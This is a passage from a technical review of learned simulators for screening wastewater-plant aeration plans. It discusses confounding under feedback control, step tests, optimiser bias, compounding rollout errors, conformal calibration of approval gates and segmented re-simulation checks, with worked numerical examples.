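| Valve −5 points | 0.666 | 0.106 | 0.014 | 0.332 |
| Recorded plan | 0.676 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
| Valve +5 points | 0.690 | 0.114 | 0.022 | 0.408 |
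| Setpoint +0.2, first third only | 0.991 | 0.226 | 0.067 | 0.773 |
| Setpoint +0.1 | 1.093 | 0.174 | 0.100 | 0.823 |

Predicted ammonium is lower than under the recorded plan for every plan that reduces aeration, and higher for every plan that increases it. Predicted nitrous oxide follows the same pattern, although low oxygen is a known cause of nitrous oxide. An operator who trusted this ranking would conclude that cutting aeration cleans the water, reduces emissions and saves electricity.

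The winning plan replaces the setpoint's abrupt steps with a moving average. This barely changes the average setpoint, yet the model predicts 74% less ammonium. The smoothed plan also departs almost three times as far from the recorded plan as any other does, so the records probably contain the least evidence about it. It would lose to the plan that lowers the setpoint by 0.1 if the weight on departure rose only from 0.15 to 0.17 and the other weights shrank in proportion.

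Simethy and colleagues call the sign of the setpoint response "non-monotone" and attribute this to the process regime, because switching between aerated and unaerated phases changes the balance between nitrification, denitrification and nitrous-oxide formation. They describe the results as learned associations, not as causal effects of aeration. Only nitrous oxide fits the term "non-monotone", since in one window both raising and lowering the setpoint reduce it at step 1,000. Ammonium rises with the setpoint in every case. A shift towards or away from denitrification does not readily explain the extra ammonium, because denitrification consumes nitrate, not ammonium. Three windows are too few to rule out a regime effect, but if the regime determined the sign of the ammonium response, that sign would probably vary between such different windows.

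A simulator's ranking of plans helps an operator only if it reflects what each plan would do to the plant, which is a causal question. The paper argues that ranking plans consistently matters more than the absolute accuracy of the simulator's curves, but it declines to make a causal claim, so it leaves open whether the ranking is useful.

### How feedback control can reverse an effect

Another possible explanation is that the model learned how the controller behaves. If Avedøre's feedback control adds air when a heavy load of ammonium arrives, the records will contain many hours in which high setpoints and high ammonium occur together. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a third quantity, here the incoming load, drives both the control and the outcome.

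A small example shows how far this can go. Let y be ammonium, u the air supply and L a load that no sensor measures, all expressed as differences from their averages. More air lowers ammonium, and the controller adds air as the load rises:

y = L − 2u

u = 0.4L + e

Here e is any variation in air that has nothing to do with the load, such as an operator's manual change. If L has a variance of 25, a straight line fitted to records of u and y has the slope

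slope = 10 / (4 + variance of e) − 2

| Variance of e | Fitted effect of one unit of air | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | −0.75 | −2 |
| 46 | −1.8 | −2 |

In the top row, where the air supply always follows the controller's formula, L equals 2.5u, so y equals 0.5u. The fitted line predicts every reading perfectly, including readings held back for testing. But an operator who used it to predict the effect of cutting the air by three units would expect ammonium to fall by 1.5, when it would actually rise by 6. Ten more years of records under the same controller would give the same wrong slope. For a simple fit to come within 10% of the true effect, the independent variation in the air supply would need more than eleven times the variance that the controller produces.

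CCSS-RS uses more information than this straight line does. Its history includes recent ammonium readings and its disturbances include the inflow, so it can partly infer the load. But much of the load in a 33-hour rollout arrives after the rollout starts, and the disturbances that the paper lists are flows, airflow and temperature, not the ammonium content of the sewage. In a test on records, the model also receives the setpoints that the controller later chose. These carry information about the load that later arrived, and using it lowers the test error. In screening, an operator proposes the setpoints, so they do not contain this information.

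The probes may have made the problem worse by keeping the recorded airflow unchanged. A higher setpoint has most of its effect through airflow, so the probes may have removed much of the true effect and left mostly the association that the controller created.

A model can also be accurate without representing the controls well. Simethy and colleagues report average coefficient sizes of 6.24 for disturbances, 2.85 for states and 0.46 for controls in the CCSS-IX model of Agtrup. Where controls contribute so little to the prediction, an error in their effect may reduce accuracy only slightly.

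The published results do not show which explanation is right at Avedøre. It would help to repeat the probe in 1,000 windows, comparing the recorded plan with a higher and a lower setpoint in each. At 1.2 seconds per rollout, this would take about an hour on an ordinary processor. If the sign were wrong in nearly all the windows, confounding would be the more likely explanation, and the plant would have good reason not to use the model to judge aeration plans.

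### Step tests and their cost

Control engineers have studied this problem for decades as closed-loop identification, which means fitting a model to data collected while the system's controller is running. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, examined when this is possible and how accurate it can be. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) lists water treatment among the systems whose data usually come from normal operation under feedback. The control then depends on the disturbances, so several methods that work well without feedback give biased results.

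One of the exercises uses 10,000 measurements from a system whose true behavior is known. An output-error model, which simulates the output from the control input alone and treats the remaining error as unstructured noise, differs greatly from the true system even with the correct number of parameters. A Box-Jenkins model, which also describes how disturbances persist over time, closely matches the true system. Spectral analysis produces a false peak in the system's response with low estimated uncertainty, so a narrow error band does not rule out this kind of bias.

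Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, likewise trace the bias to the correlation between control and noise, and show how a suitable noise model can avoid it. According to Linköping University, this works only if the model is flexible enough to describe the true system and the data contain enough excitation, meaning movement in the controls that reveals their effect. A varying setpoint can provide this excitation.

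The direct way to add excitation in a treatment plant is a step test, in which engineers deliberately change a setpoint at times that do not depend on the load and record what follows. Because they then know e in the example above, they can divide the covariance of y and e by the covariance of u and e, which gives exactly −2 however small the steps are. The two-stage method in the Linköping exercises is similar. It first estimates the part of the control movement that comes from the deliberate changes, then relates the output to that part alone.

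Small steps need many repetitions because changes in load also affect ammonium. In the example, the estimated effect has a standard error of 5/(s√n) after n independent trials with steps of standard deviation s. A 95% margin of about ±0.5 requires 100 trials if s = 2 and 400 if s = 1. At one trial every six hours, the test takes 25 days with the larger steps and 100 days with the smaller ones, which disturb the plant less.

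The risk also depends on the plant's operating point. With a KO of 0.4, lowering oxygen from 1.5 to 1.3 milligrams per litre slows nitrification by about 3%, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 slows it by 23%. Plants trying to save electricity mainly need to know what happens at low setpoints, where a test is most likely to break a permit limit or cause a burst of nitrous oxide. A careful test programme would start well inside the limits, avoid storms, and have an operator ready to restore the old setting. Tests lasting hours would still not reveal a loss of nitrifiers that develops over weeks.

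A few unplanned steps in the records are not enough. The model at Veas missed a methanol fault even though its training data included three earlier ones. If those three each lasted four hours, like the missed one, they made up roughly 0.4% of the training samples. Bøhn and colleagues suggest changing the model to detect departures from the dosing formula. In the example, this means giving the model e as a separate input, which is possible where engineers know the controller's formula and measure everything that goes into it.

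### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

When an operator uses a model to choose the best of many plans, its prediction for the chosen plan will tend to be too favourable, even if its predictions for each individual plan are unbiased. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The plan that looks best is the one with the most favourable error, which averages 1.54σ. If σ is 0.8 milligrams per litre, the chosen plan will on average turn out about 1.2 milligrams per litre worse than predicted. The average error rises to 2.51σ with 100 plans and 3.24σ with 1,000.

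Errors shared across the plans' predictions reduce this effect. If the model underestimates the morning load, it does so for all ten plans, and their order stays the same. When the correlation between errors is ρ, the gap shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Real differences in quality between the plans also reduce the effect. But a gate compares each prediction with a fixed limit, so a shared error does not cancel there. An error of one milligram in the forecast load could lead the gate to wrongly approve all ten plans.

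The problem is worse with unfamiliar plans, because the model's errors on them are likely to be larger. If ten plans are equally good, but the model's error is σ = 0.2 on nine familiar ones and σ = 1.0 on one unfamiliar one, the unfamiliar plan will look best about 38% of the time, instead of the 10% expected if the errors were all the same size. When it does look best, it will look about 1.0 better than it is. The smoothed setpoint plan at Avedøre may be an example, although no one can tell without trying it.

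An optimiser makes the problem worse because it searches wherever the predictions look good, including combinations of settings that no operator has tried. It is especially dangerous if the model gets the sign of an effect wrong. In the confounding example, the fitted model predicts that less air means less ammonium, so saving electricity no longer appears to conflict with keeping the water clean, and the optimiser cuts the air to the lowest setting allowed. New measurements do not correct the error, since the controller responds to rising ammonium by trying to cut the air further.

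Some simulation evidence supports this. Among low-oxygen plans on the BSM2 virtual plant, Simethy and colleagues found that safe plans saved a median of 2.41% of aeration energy, while unsafe plans saved up to 7.02%. An operator who ranks plans by savings will therefore tend to pick unsafe ones. When the researchers chose the plan with the best prediction in each of three groups, one of the chosen plans was unsafe, but three groups are too few to estimate a rate.

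A common defence is to subtract a penalty from a plan's score when the model's predictions for that plan are uncertain. Developers use this penalty in offline reinforcement learning, where software learns a control policy from stored data. The weight on departure in the CCSS-RS ranking is a crude version of it. The penalty can discourage unusual plans, but it does little against confounding, because a model fitted to confounded records can make wrong predictions with low estimated uncertainty.

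### Errors that build up during a rollout

Many simulators predict one step, feed that prediction back in as if it were a measurement, and repeat. Errors then accumulate. If each step adds a new error ε and multiplies the existing error by a factor g, the total after T steps is

ε (g^T − 1) / (g − 1)

With ε = 0.01 and g = 0.99, the error is 0.63 after 100 steps and levels off at 1.0. With g = 1.01, it is 1.7 after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000. One-step accuracy determines ε, but g matters far more over a long horizon. CCSS-RS has built-in decay that damps old errors, which may be one reason its error grows only modestly with the horizon. The rollouts that diverged at Agtrup show that this decay is not always enough.

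In *Deep Learning Based Simulators for the Phosphorus Removal Process Control*, Mohammadi, Stokholm-Bjerregaard and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem while building simulators to train a controller by reinforcement learning. They fitted six models to 19 months of records from Agtrup, where the plant doses iron salts to remove phosphate. All six were more than 97% accurate one step ahead, which is fairly easy to achieve because phosphate changes little in two minutes. Over simulated three-hour runs, the LSTM and the two linear models drifted towards constant values. The three transformer-based models, which weigh all parts of the recent history against one another, followed the rises and falls better but got the levels wrong. No model was best in every season, and none predicted the sudden changes.

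More importantly for screening, the researchers gave the simulator only the doses that the plant had actually used in these tests. The plant had set those doses by feedback from the phosphate reading, so the confounding problem applies here too. A learning controller would choose different doses, and the tests don't show how the simulator would respond to them.

One remedy for compounding errors is to train the model on its own predictions, so that it learns to recover from its mistakes. Mohammadi, Ortiz-Arroyo and colleagues did this with an LSTM at the same plant in *Improved Long Short-Term Memory-based Wastewater Treatment Simulators for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Over runs of 1,440 steps, the best version cut the average squared error from 0.92 to 0.52, although it increased the error in some months.

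| Month | Squared error, original model | Squared error, best retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| November | 0.075 | 0.572 |
| December | 0.122 | 0.712 |
| January | 0.121 | 0.358 |
| May | 1.904 | 0.633 |
| June | 1.942 | 0.642 |

From November to January the retrained model was three to eight times worse, though by February it was better again. The researchers also chose their settings using the error on the same 365 runs they report, so the reported gain is probably too large. They measured their headline improvement of up to 98% with dynamic time warping, which stretches the time axis to line up two curves before comparing them. In November, one retrained version scored about 30 times better than the original on that measure, but its squared error was six times higher. Anyone choosing a model to screen control changes has to decide beforehand which kind of error matters.

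Another remedy is to replace some of the predictions with real values. Mohammadi, Ortiz-Arroyo and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Step Simulation Improvement for Time Series Using Exogenous State Variables*, reduced the squared error by 55% by supplying the actual values of certain other variables at every step. This works on past data, but when an operator screens a new plan, those values do not exist yet, and recorded values would be wrong if the plan would alter those variables.

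Training on long rollouts reduces compounding errors but may make confounding harder to avoid. It pushes a model towards the output-error form, which failed in the Linköping exercise. In this form, the model has to attribute nearly everything after the starting point to the controls. One-step training with a good description of the disturbances handles feedback better but does less to keep long rollouts stable. CCSS-RS training puts most weight on the end of a long rollout, so it seems closer to the output-error form. A developer who reduces the 33-hour error should therefore recheck the model's response to the controls.

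### Sign constraints and hybrid models

If engineers know the direction of an effect, they can build it into the model. A sign constraint either restricts the network so that predicted ammonium can never rise with the oxygen setpoint, or adds a penalty in training whenever it does. This would prevent the reversal seen at Avedøre, but it would not make the size of the effect right. In the confounding example with no independent variation, the best fit under the constraint has a slope of zero. The model would predict that cutting the air does no harm, and a gate based on it would still approve the cut.

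Constraints also suit only some relationships. Ammonium responds to oxygen in a fairly dependable direction, but nitrous oxide forms by several routes and can rise or fall with oxygen, so fixing the direction of its response could introduce a new error.

CCSS-IX makes its equations readable, which should help engineers find wrong signs, but the check that Simethy and colleagues report tests only the size of the learned links between variables. They compared these links with eight known from the literature, and six passed. A link passed if its size was at least 5% of the largest influence on the same variable, so a model in which oxygen increases ammonium would pass as easily as one in which oxygen reduces it. The eight links also connect only measured states, such as oxygen and nitrate, and do not cover the setpoints and valves that an operator changes.

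Hybrid models can estimate both the direction and a plausible size of a control change's effect. If mass balances and a Monod term describe nitrification, extra oxygen speeds it up, but by less when oxygen is already high, and only a few rates have to be estimated from plant records. *A Hybrid Approach of Transfer Learning and Physics-Informed Modeling* (2024) applies this kind of physical knowledge at an industrial treatment plant to improve predictions of dissolved oxygen. Better prediction alone would not show that a hybrid model responds correctly to a changed setpoint.

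A parallel hybrid can bring back the whole mistake if its learned part may use the air supply as an input. Suppose the mechanistic part has the true effect of −2. In the example with no independent variation, the remaining error is L, which equals 2.5u, so the learned part adds +2.5 and the total is again +0.5. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the controls out of the learned part, or by using a serial hybrid in which the learned part supplies a reaction rate and the oxygen term stays fixed.

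For aeration, combining a serial hybrid model with a small set of step tests looks like the strongest option. The model's equations limit how wrong the predicted response can be, so the tests need to estimate only a few parameters instead of a whole network. A plant that cannot run these tests could still use a learned simulator to forecast under its usual control, but it would have little basis for using the simulator to approve a lower oxygen setpoint.

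## Checking whether a proposed change resembles past operation

A learned simulator has little relevant data when a plan differs from everything in the plant's records, so a gate can refuse such plans whatever the model predicts. CCSS-IX has a support check for this purpose. Simethy and colleagues base its cut-off on conformal risk control, a statistical method for limiting a model's error rate, and they claim "finite-sample coverage guarantees" for the decision rule in their abstract. The check is a sensible filter, but the guarantee only limits how often it flags ordinary operation and sets no limit on how often it passes an unsafe plan.

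### The support score in CCSS-IX

At Avedøre, the check compares each proposal with 64 windows from the calibration block, a stretch of data that the researchers held back from training. It summarises each window as two lists of numbers, one for the recent context and one for the control plan that followed. It then finds the ten windows whose contexts are closest to the present one and calculates

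context distance = average distance from the present context to those ten contexts

plan distance = average distance from the proposed plan to the plans used in those ten windows

support score = 0.35 × context distance + 0.65 × plan distance

A proposal passes if its score is no higher than the 90% quantile of the scores in the calibration block. Because the check compares plans only across similar situations, a low oxygen setpoint that is routine on dry nights can count as unusual during a storm. Simethy and colleagues give the plan distance the larger weight because they are more worried about unfamiliar plans in familiar situations. They use the same weights at every plant.

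Because the score is a sum, a routine plan can offset an unusual situation. For example, if the cut-off were 1.0, a context distance of 2.0 and a plan distance of 0.4 would give 0.96 and pass. The score also leaves out the forecast of inflow and other disturbances, so a coming storm does not raise the score until the storm affects the recent readings.

Averaging over ten plans can also give a setpoint that nobody has tried the same score as one that operators used five times. Suppose that the oxygen setpoint alone describes a plan, and that operators used 0.5 in five of the ten windows and 2.0 in the other five. Proposals of 0.5, 1.25 and 2.0 then all have an average distance of 0.75.

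The reference set is also very small. Ten neighbours make up almost a sixth of the 64 windows, so some of them may not be close. The model learned from more than 14 months of data, and a plan that was common in those months will look new if it is missing from the 64 windows. Engineers could fix this by searching the training data for neighbours and using the calibration block only to set the cut-off.

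### Other ways to mark a valid range

The process industries have long had the same problem. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2020) reports that most earlier work kept each input between its own lower and upper bounds. These limits allow combinations that never occurred, such as the highest inflow with the lowest air supply. A stricter method uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data. But if the data form two separate clusters, the hull also includes the empty space between them.

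A one-class classifier learns the outline of the data from examples of normal operation alone. Schweidtmann and colleagues used a one-class support vector machine, which accepts a point x if

Σ αᵢ exp(−γ ‖x − xᵢ‖²) ≥ ρ

The xᵢ are data points on or outside the learned boundary, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the threshold ρ. Points close to x add the most to the sum, so the classifier can exclude holes and gaps in the data.

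The researchers compared the two methods on eight artificial data sets with two inputs each. They trained a small neural network on each set and used an optimiser to search the permitted region for the lowest predicted value. Because they knew the true function, they could measure the network's error at the point the optimiser returned.

| Shape of the data | Error with convex hull | Error with one-class classifier |
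|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with a hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with a hole | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The classifier reduced the error in five cases and made almost no difference in the other three.

Schweidtmann and colleagues also applied the method to about 10,000 records from an industrial sulfur recovery unit in Priolo, Italy. The data had 20 inputs, with holes and a separate cluster, so a convex hull would have included regions without data. The optimiser found an air flow inside the learned boundary in a third of a second. The researchers had no physical model of the unit and did not test the setting on the unit, so this case shows that the method is practical but not that it prevents mistakes.

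Another option is to train several models and refuse a plan when their predictions disagree. Ten copies of CCSS-RS would take about an hour to train and 12 seconds to run on a 1,000-step plan. Disagreement tracks prediction error more closely than distance from past operation does, but it does not reveal errors that all the models share, such as an effect learned with the wrong sign from confounded records.

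A Gaussian process is a type of model that gives a variance with each prediction. With a single noise-free data point at distance d, and a length scale ℓ that sets how quickly similarity fades, the variance as a share of its maximum is

1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

In a Gaussian process model with a squared-exponential kernel, the predictive variance grows with distance from the data. With a single noise-free data point, it reaches 22% of its prior value at half a length scale, 63% at one and 98% at two. Once engineers have fixed the model's settings, the variance depends on where the data points lie and not on what the sensors measured there. It therefore measures how novel a proposed change is, and would not reveal that the model had the sign of the change's effect wrong.

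### Setting the cut-off with conformal prediction

All of these scores need a cut-off, and conformal prediction offers a principled way to choose one. It assumes that the calibration windows and the new window are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. If the cut-off is the calibration score with rank

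(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

counting from the smallest, the new score will exceed it with probability at most α. This holds for any model and any distribution of scores.

For 64 windows and α = 10%, the rank is 65 × 0.9 = 58.5, which rounds up to 59. A new window passes with probability 59/65, or 90.8%. Simethy and colleagues describe a plain 90% quantile, which by the usual definition is the 58th smallest score. That gives 89.2%, so the correction makes little difference here.

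The size of the calibration block matters more, because 90.8% is an average over all the blocks a plant might have drawn, and a plant has only one. The share of ordinary windows that pass that block's cut-off follows a Beta(59, 6) distribution, with a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.036. The check has a 7% chance of flagging more than 15% of ordinary windows and a 10% chance of flagging fewer than 5%. Simethy and colleagues acknowledge that their small block makes the cut-off noisy. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 would take about 900 independent windows, roughly the number of separate 1,000-step windows in the whole two-year Avedøre record.

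The calculation also assumes that the software scores calibration windows in the same way as new ones. In the paper's formula, the ten neighbours come from the same 64 windows that set the cut-off. If each calibration window counts as its own nearest neighbour, one of its ten distances is zero and its score is roughly a tenth too low. New windows have no such match, so the check would flag more than 10% of ordinary operation, which is an error on the cautious side. The paper also mentions a "score-train" block of the same size, and if the neighbours come from there, as they may, the problem does not arise.

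### What the guarantee covers

Conformal risk control extends this idea from a yes-or-no flag to other kinds of loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a setting λ that makes a system more cautious as it rises. Each calibration case i has a loss Lᵢ(λ), which is at most B and never increases with λ. The method picks the smallest λ for which

( L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B ) / (n + 1) ≤ α

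The extra B assigns the new case the worst possible loss. If the cases are exchangeable, and the most cautious setting keeps every loss at or below α, the expected loss on the next case is at most α. The bound can be quite tight. In a test on medical images with 1,000 calibration cases and a 10% target, the average loss was 9.87%.

The guarantee's meaning for a gate depends on which events the loss counts. The CCSS-IX support score uses contexts and plans but no outcomes, so the matching loss is 1 whenever an ordinary window scores above the cut-off. The guarantee therefore limits how often the check flags ordinary windows. The cut-off would be the same even if every plan in the calibration block had broken the nitrous-oxide limit.

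The method does not guarantee that at most 10% of approvals are unsafe, although a plant manager could easily think so because Simethy and colleagues call the 10% a "target risk". When the researchers relied on the support check alone at Avedøre, the unsafe acceptance rate was 27%.

A plant could get a guarantee about outcomes by calibrating on prediction errors. For each calibration window, engineers would subtract the predicted peak from the true peak, then take the 59th smallest of the 64 differences as a safety margin. The gate would approve a plan only if its predicted peak plus the margin is below the limit. An approved plan can be unsafe only if the model underestimates its peak by more than the margin, which happens for at most 10% of plans if the exchangeability assumption holds. If the margin were 1.1 milligrams per litre and the ammonium limit were 5, the gate would refuse every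 plan with a predicted peak of 3.9 or more.

This approach needs true outcomes, so engineers can calibrate it only on plans that the plant carried out. The lowest error rate that 64 windows can support is 1/65, or about 1.5%, and a target of 1% needs at least 99 windows.

A plant would do better to limit unsafe approvals and report needless refusals separately than to control regret, which counts both. A stricter gate has fewer unsafe approvals but more needless refusals, so regret can rise as λ rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their rule can fail almost completely with such a loss. One repair replaces each loss with its worst value at that setting or any stricter one. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), this keeps the guarantee for small samples, while applying the same repair to the average loss gives a guarantee only for very large ones.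 Repairing each loss this way is of little use for regret, because the strictest gate refuses every safe plan.

### The error rate among approved plans

Even the margin based on prediction errors limits false-safe approvals as a share of all proposals, not of approved ones. With a 10% limit, up to 20% of approvals could be unsafe if the gate approves half of the proposals, and all of them could be if it approves one in ten. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) explains that the rate among accepted cases is harder to control because it is a ratio whose denominator, the number of accepted cases, is random.

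*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) describes a method that first selects which cases to accept, then controls the expected loss among them. Selection breaks exchangeability if only the calibration data determine the selection threshold, because the new case had no part in setting it. One version of the method solves this by recalculating the threshold for every new case, with that case included. The other sets the thresholds once and adds a safety allowance for sampling error.

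A fixed threshold is easier to use, but the allowance is large for small samples. At 90% confidence, with only one pair of thresholds to consider, it is

√( ln 40 / 2n )

For 64 windows this is 0.17, so the method could not certify a 10% error rate even with no observed errors. If the gate accepted 70% of proposals and made no errors, the plant would need 456 independent windows. Choosing among 100 pairs of thresholds would raise that number to about 960. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues used 10,000 calibration images and measured a risk of 9.5–9.6% against a target of 10%. Their method gives no guarantee for rejected cases, which it leaves to a person or another model.

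A plant that fixes its gate in advance and then learns the true outcomes of the approved plans can use a simpler method, the Clopper–Pearson bound. This bound turns k errors in n independent cases into an upper limit on the true error rate, and *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses it for accepted answers. If two of 50 approved plans were unsafe, the observed error rate is 4%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is 12%.

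The same paper warns that the overall limit can be low even when many of the approvals in a small group are unsafe. If 90% of approvals are for dry weather and 2% of those are unsafe, while 40% of the wet-weather approvals are unsafe, the overall rate is only 5.8%. Fifty approvals would include about five in wet weather, and even if all five were safe, the upper limit on the unsafe rate for that group would be 45%. A plant that will use the gate during storms has to collect evidence from many storms.

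### Seasons and neighbouring windows

Data from treatment plants violate the exchangeability assumption in several ways, most obviously because the seasons change. Simethy and colleagues calibrate on one part of the record and test on a later part, so the two may differ in temperature, inflow and bacteria.

If the plant calibrated a novelty score, unfamiliar winter conditions lead to more refusals, which operators will notice. If it calibrated a margin based on prediction errors, errors in winter can exceed that margin, and the gate then approves more unsafe plans without any visible warning. Errors can grow quickly, as in the Veas pilot, where one model's squared error more than tripled between early winter and February.

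If engineers can bound the size of the shift, they can widen the margin to match. Suppose the shift changes the probability of any event by at most five percentage points. The plant can then keep its 90% guarantee by calibrating at 95%, which means using the 62nd smallest of the 64 scores. A shift of nine points would require calibrating at 99%, which needs more than 64 windows.

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) apply a more refined version of this idea to simulated vehicles. They train a model to generate typical prediction errors for a measurable condition, such as traffic density, and widen the result to allow for the difference between generated and real errors. They tested it in ten environments that differed progressively more from the original. The fixed calibration led to frequent safety violations when the vehicle could not correct its plan along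 the way, while the two robust versions stayed close to perfect safety and the 90% coverage target. At a treatment plant, the measured condition could be water temperature or inflow. But engineers would need data from each kind of condition, or from similar ones, to know how large a shift is.

Windows that are close in time also resemble one another. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, show that this often does less harm than one might expect. If the statistical behavior of the series does not change over time, the loss of coverage is at most

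τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)

for any gap τ, where β(τ) measures how much dependence remains between parts of the series that are τ windows apart. If windows become independent at a gap of three, 64 of them guarantee a coverage of at least 85% instead of 90%, and 640 would guarantee 89.5%. But if the windows started only one step apart, as the candidates in the CCSS-RS accuracy test did, the dependence would extend across the whole block and the bound would be useless. Dependence also makes the cut-off noisier: if 64 windows hold only as much information as 16 independent ones, the standard deviation of the coverage roughly doubles, to 0.07.

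Barber and Pananjady also point out that the first calibration windows may be closely related to the training data just before them, which can make their errors unusually small. A gap between the training and calibration blocks is therefore sensible. None of this accounts for seasonal changes, since it assumes that the plant's behavior is stable.

Online methods avoid both assumptions by adjusting the threshold q as outcomes arrive. After each outcome, the threshold rises by η(1 − α) if the error exceeded it and falls by ηα if it did not, where η is the step size. At α = 10%, one error above the threshold raises it as much as nine errors within it lower it. In the long run, the share of errors within the threshold approaches 90%, even if conditions keep changing.

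Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, adapt this to predictions over many steps. The outcome of a rollout is unknown until its horizon has passed, so they keep several thresholds and update them in turn. In a simulated five-second quadcopter flight, their bound covered the true disturbance 98.77% of the time, against a target of 90%.

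A long-run coverage guarantee takes a long time to become useful at a treatment plant, because a 33-hour horizon gives only about 265 separate outcomes a year. If errors never exceed 4 milligrams per litre and the step size is 0.1, the standard bound for these methods allows coverage to be 15 percentage points below target after a year, so a nominal 90% could be 75%. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so failures could cluster, and a gate that is right 90% of the time could still be wrong in every storm. The gate would learn only from plans that operators carried out, which would provide no evidence of whether its refusals were necessary.

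### Plans that people or software choose

The calibration windows contain plans from normal operation, but operators use a screening tool when they want to try something else. Their proposals therefore differ from the calibration plans even in the same season and weather. The support check reduces this difference by rejecting the most unusual proposals, but those that pass may still resemble past operation less, on average, than the calibration plans do.

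An optimiser makes the mismatch much worse because it tends to select plans whose peaks the model underestimates. If each plan has a 10% chance of an underestimate larger than the safety margin, and the errors are independent, a search over ten plans has a 65% chance of including at least one such plan. The 10% guarantee holds for a plan that someone picks without looking at the predictions, but not for the plan that a search selects.

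*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) deals with this problem by using the adjustable setting to control how the software chooses its actions, so that the calibration accounts for how those choices change the data. Rahaman and colleagues, by contrast, leave for future work the shifts that arise when the environment responds to a plan. The practical equivalent at a treatment plant would be to treat each complete search as one calibration case. The optimiser would compare its candidates and pick one, and engineers would record whether that plan was safe. They would need at least 99 cases for a 1% target, and would have to start again whenever they changed the optimiser or retrained the model. Some of the chosen plans would be unsafe, so a simulated plant is the obvious place to begin.

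## Re-simulating a plan in segments to expose unstable approvals

A support check can show that a plan is familiar, but not that the model predicts its effects correctly. CCSS-IX therefore simulates the same plan again in consecutive segments and withholds approval if a segmented rollout crosses the limit when the uninterrupted one does not. Simethy and colleagues call this self-falsification.

### Why cutting a rollout should change nothing

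A rollout should reach the same result whether it runs without interruption or restarts partway. Mathematicians call this the semigroup property, and the training of CCSS-RS assumes it. If restarting changes the result, the rollout contains an error. This check does not require knowing the true outcome.

Shikhman (2026), in *Semigroup Consistency as a Diagnostic for Learned Physics Simulators*, gives two conditions for the property in its simplest form. The system's rules must not change over time, and the state must contain everything that affects the future. Inflow and settings change constantly at a treatment plant, but the software can allow for this by giving each segment the controls and disturbances for its own hours. The second condition is harder to meet. If each segment restarted from sensor readings alone, even a correct model could give different results for the segmented and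 uninterrupted runs, because the restart would discard the information that a toxic discharge had killed half the nitrifiers before the cut. Simethy and colleagues do not specify what information passes from one segment to the next.

A simulator that moves one step at a time and passes its whole hidden state across the cut will give exactly the same result with and without the cut, however wrong it is. The check would therefore never flag anything in a simulator of this kind, although Simethy and colleagues suggest that it can be added to any open-loop simulator.

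CCSS-RS, whose framework CCSS-IX keeps, instead computes a rollout in two passes, a method called Picard iteration. The first pass works from the starting condition, and the second uses the first pass's predictions to choose the operating regime more accurately. Splitting the rollout gives the later segment a new starting condition, which can change the result.

The growth equation dx/dt = x shows the effect. If x starts at 1, its true value after one unit of time is 2.72. Two passes over the whole interval give 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.50, while two passes over each half give (1 + ½ + ⅛)² = 2.64. With a limit of 2.6, the uninterrupted calculation wrongly approves the case, and the segmented one rejects it. Something similar may happen in CCSS-IX, although Simethy and colleagues do not identify the source of its disagreements.

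### Choosing the cuts and comparing the verdicts

The software places its cuts where the planned controls or forecast disturbances change most sharply. It first divides each signal by its median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of its values from their median, so that oxygen setpoints and inflows become comparable. If vⱼ(t) is the scaled value of signal j at step t, the size of the jump is

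jump(t) = √( Σⱼ [vⱼ(t+1) − vⱼ(t)]² )

Suppose the typical deviation is 0.1 milligrams per litre for the setpoint and 200 cubic metres per hour for the inflow. Lowering the setpoint by 0.5 counts as 5, and a rise of 600 in the inflow counts as 3. If both happen at the same step, the jump is √34, or 5.8.

This scaling fails when a setpoint keeps one value for more than half of the plan, because its median absolute deviation is then zero. The software needs a substitute to avoid dividing by zero, and if the substitute is very small, any change in that setpoint will outrank every other event.

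The software takes the three largest jumps and builds three segmented rollouts, with one, two and three cuts. With the uninterrupted rollout, each plan is simulated four times. At the speed of CCSS-RS, the four simulations would take about five seconds for 1,000 steps. The margin of each rollout is the limit minus its highest predicted value. The check flags the plan if at least one margin is negative and at least one is not.

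For a plan that the uninterrupted rollout approves, this is the same as comparing the highest of the four predicted peaks with the limit. The check therefore flags a plan only when the verdict changes, and it can miss large differences between the peaks. With a limit of 5, peaks of 1.0 and 4.9 raise no flag, while peaks of 4.9 and 5.1 do. The software also calculates the spread between the highest and lowest peaks, but uses it only to decide whether to reopen refused plans.

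### A plan that failed when cut at step 6

Simethy and colleagues illustrate the check with a low-oxygen plan from the BSM2 virtual plant, covering 16 steps. The limit applies to nitrous oxide.

| | Peak | Compared with the limit of 0.0465 |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted rollout | 0.0426 | Below |
| Rollout cut at step 6 | 0.0549 | Above |
| BSM2 simulation, treated as the truth | 0.0599 | Above |

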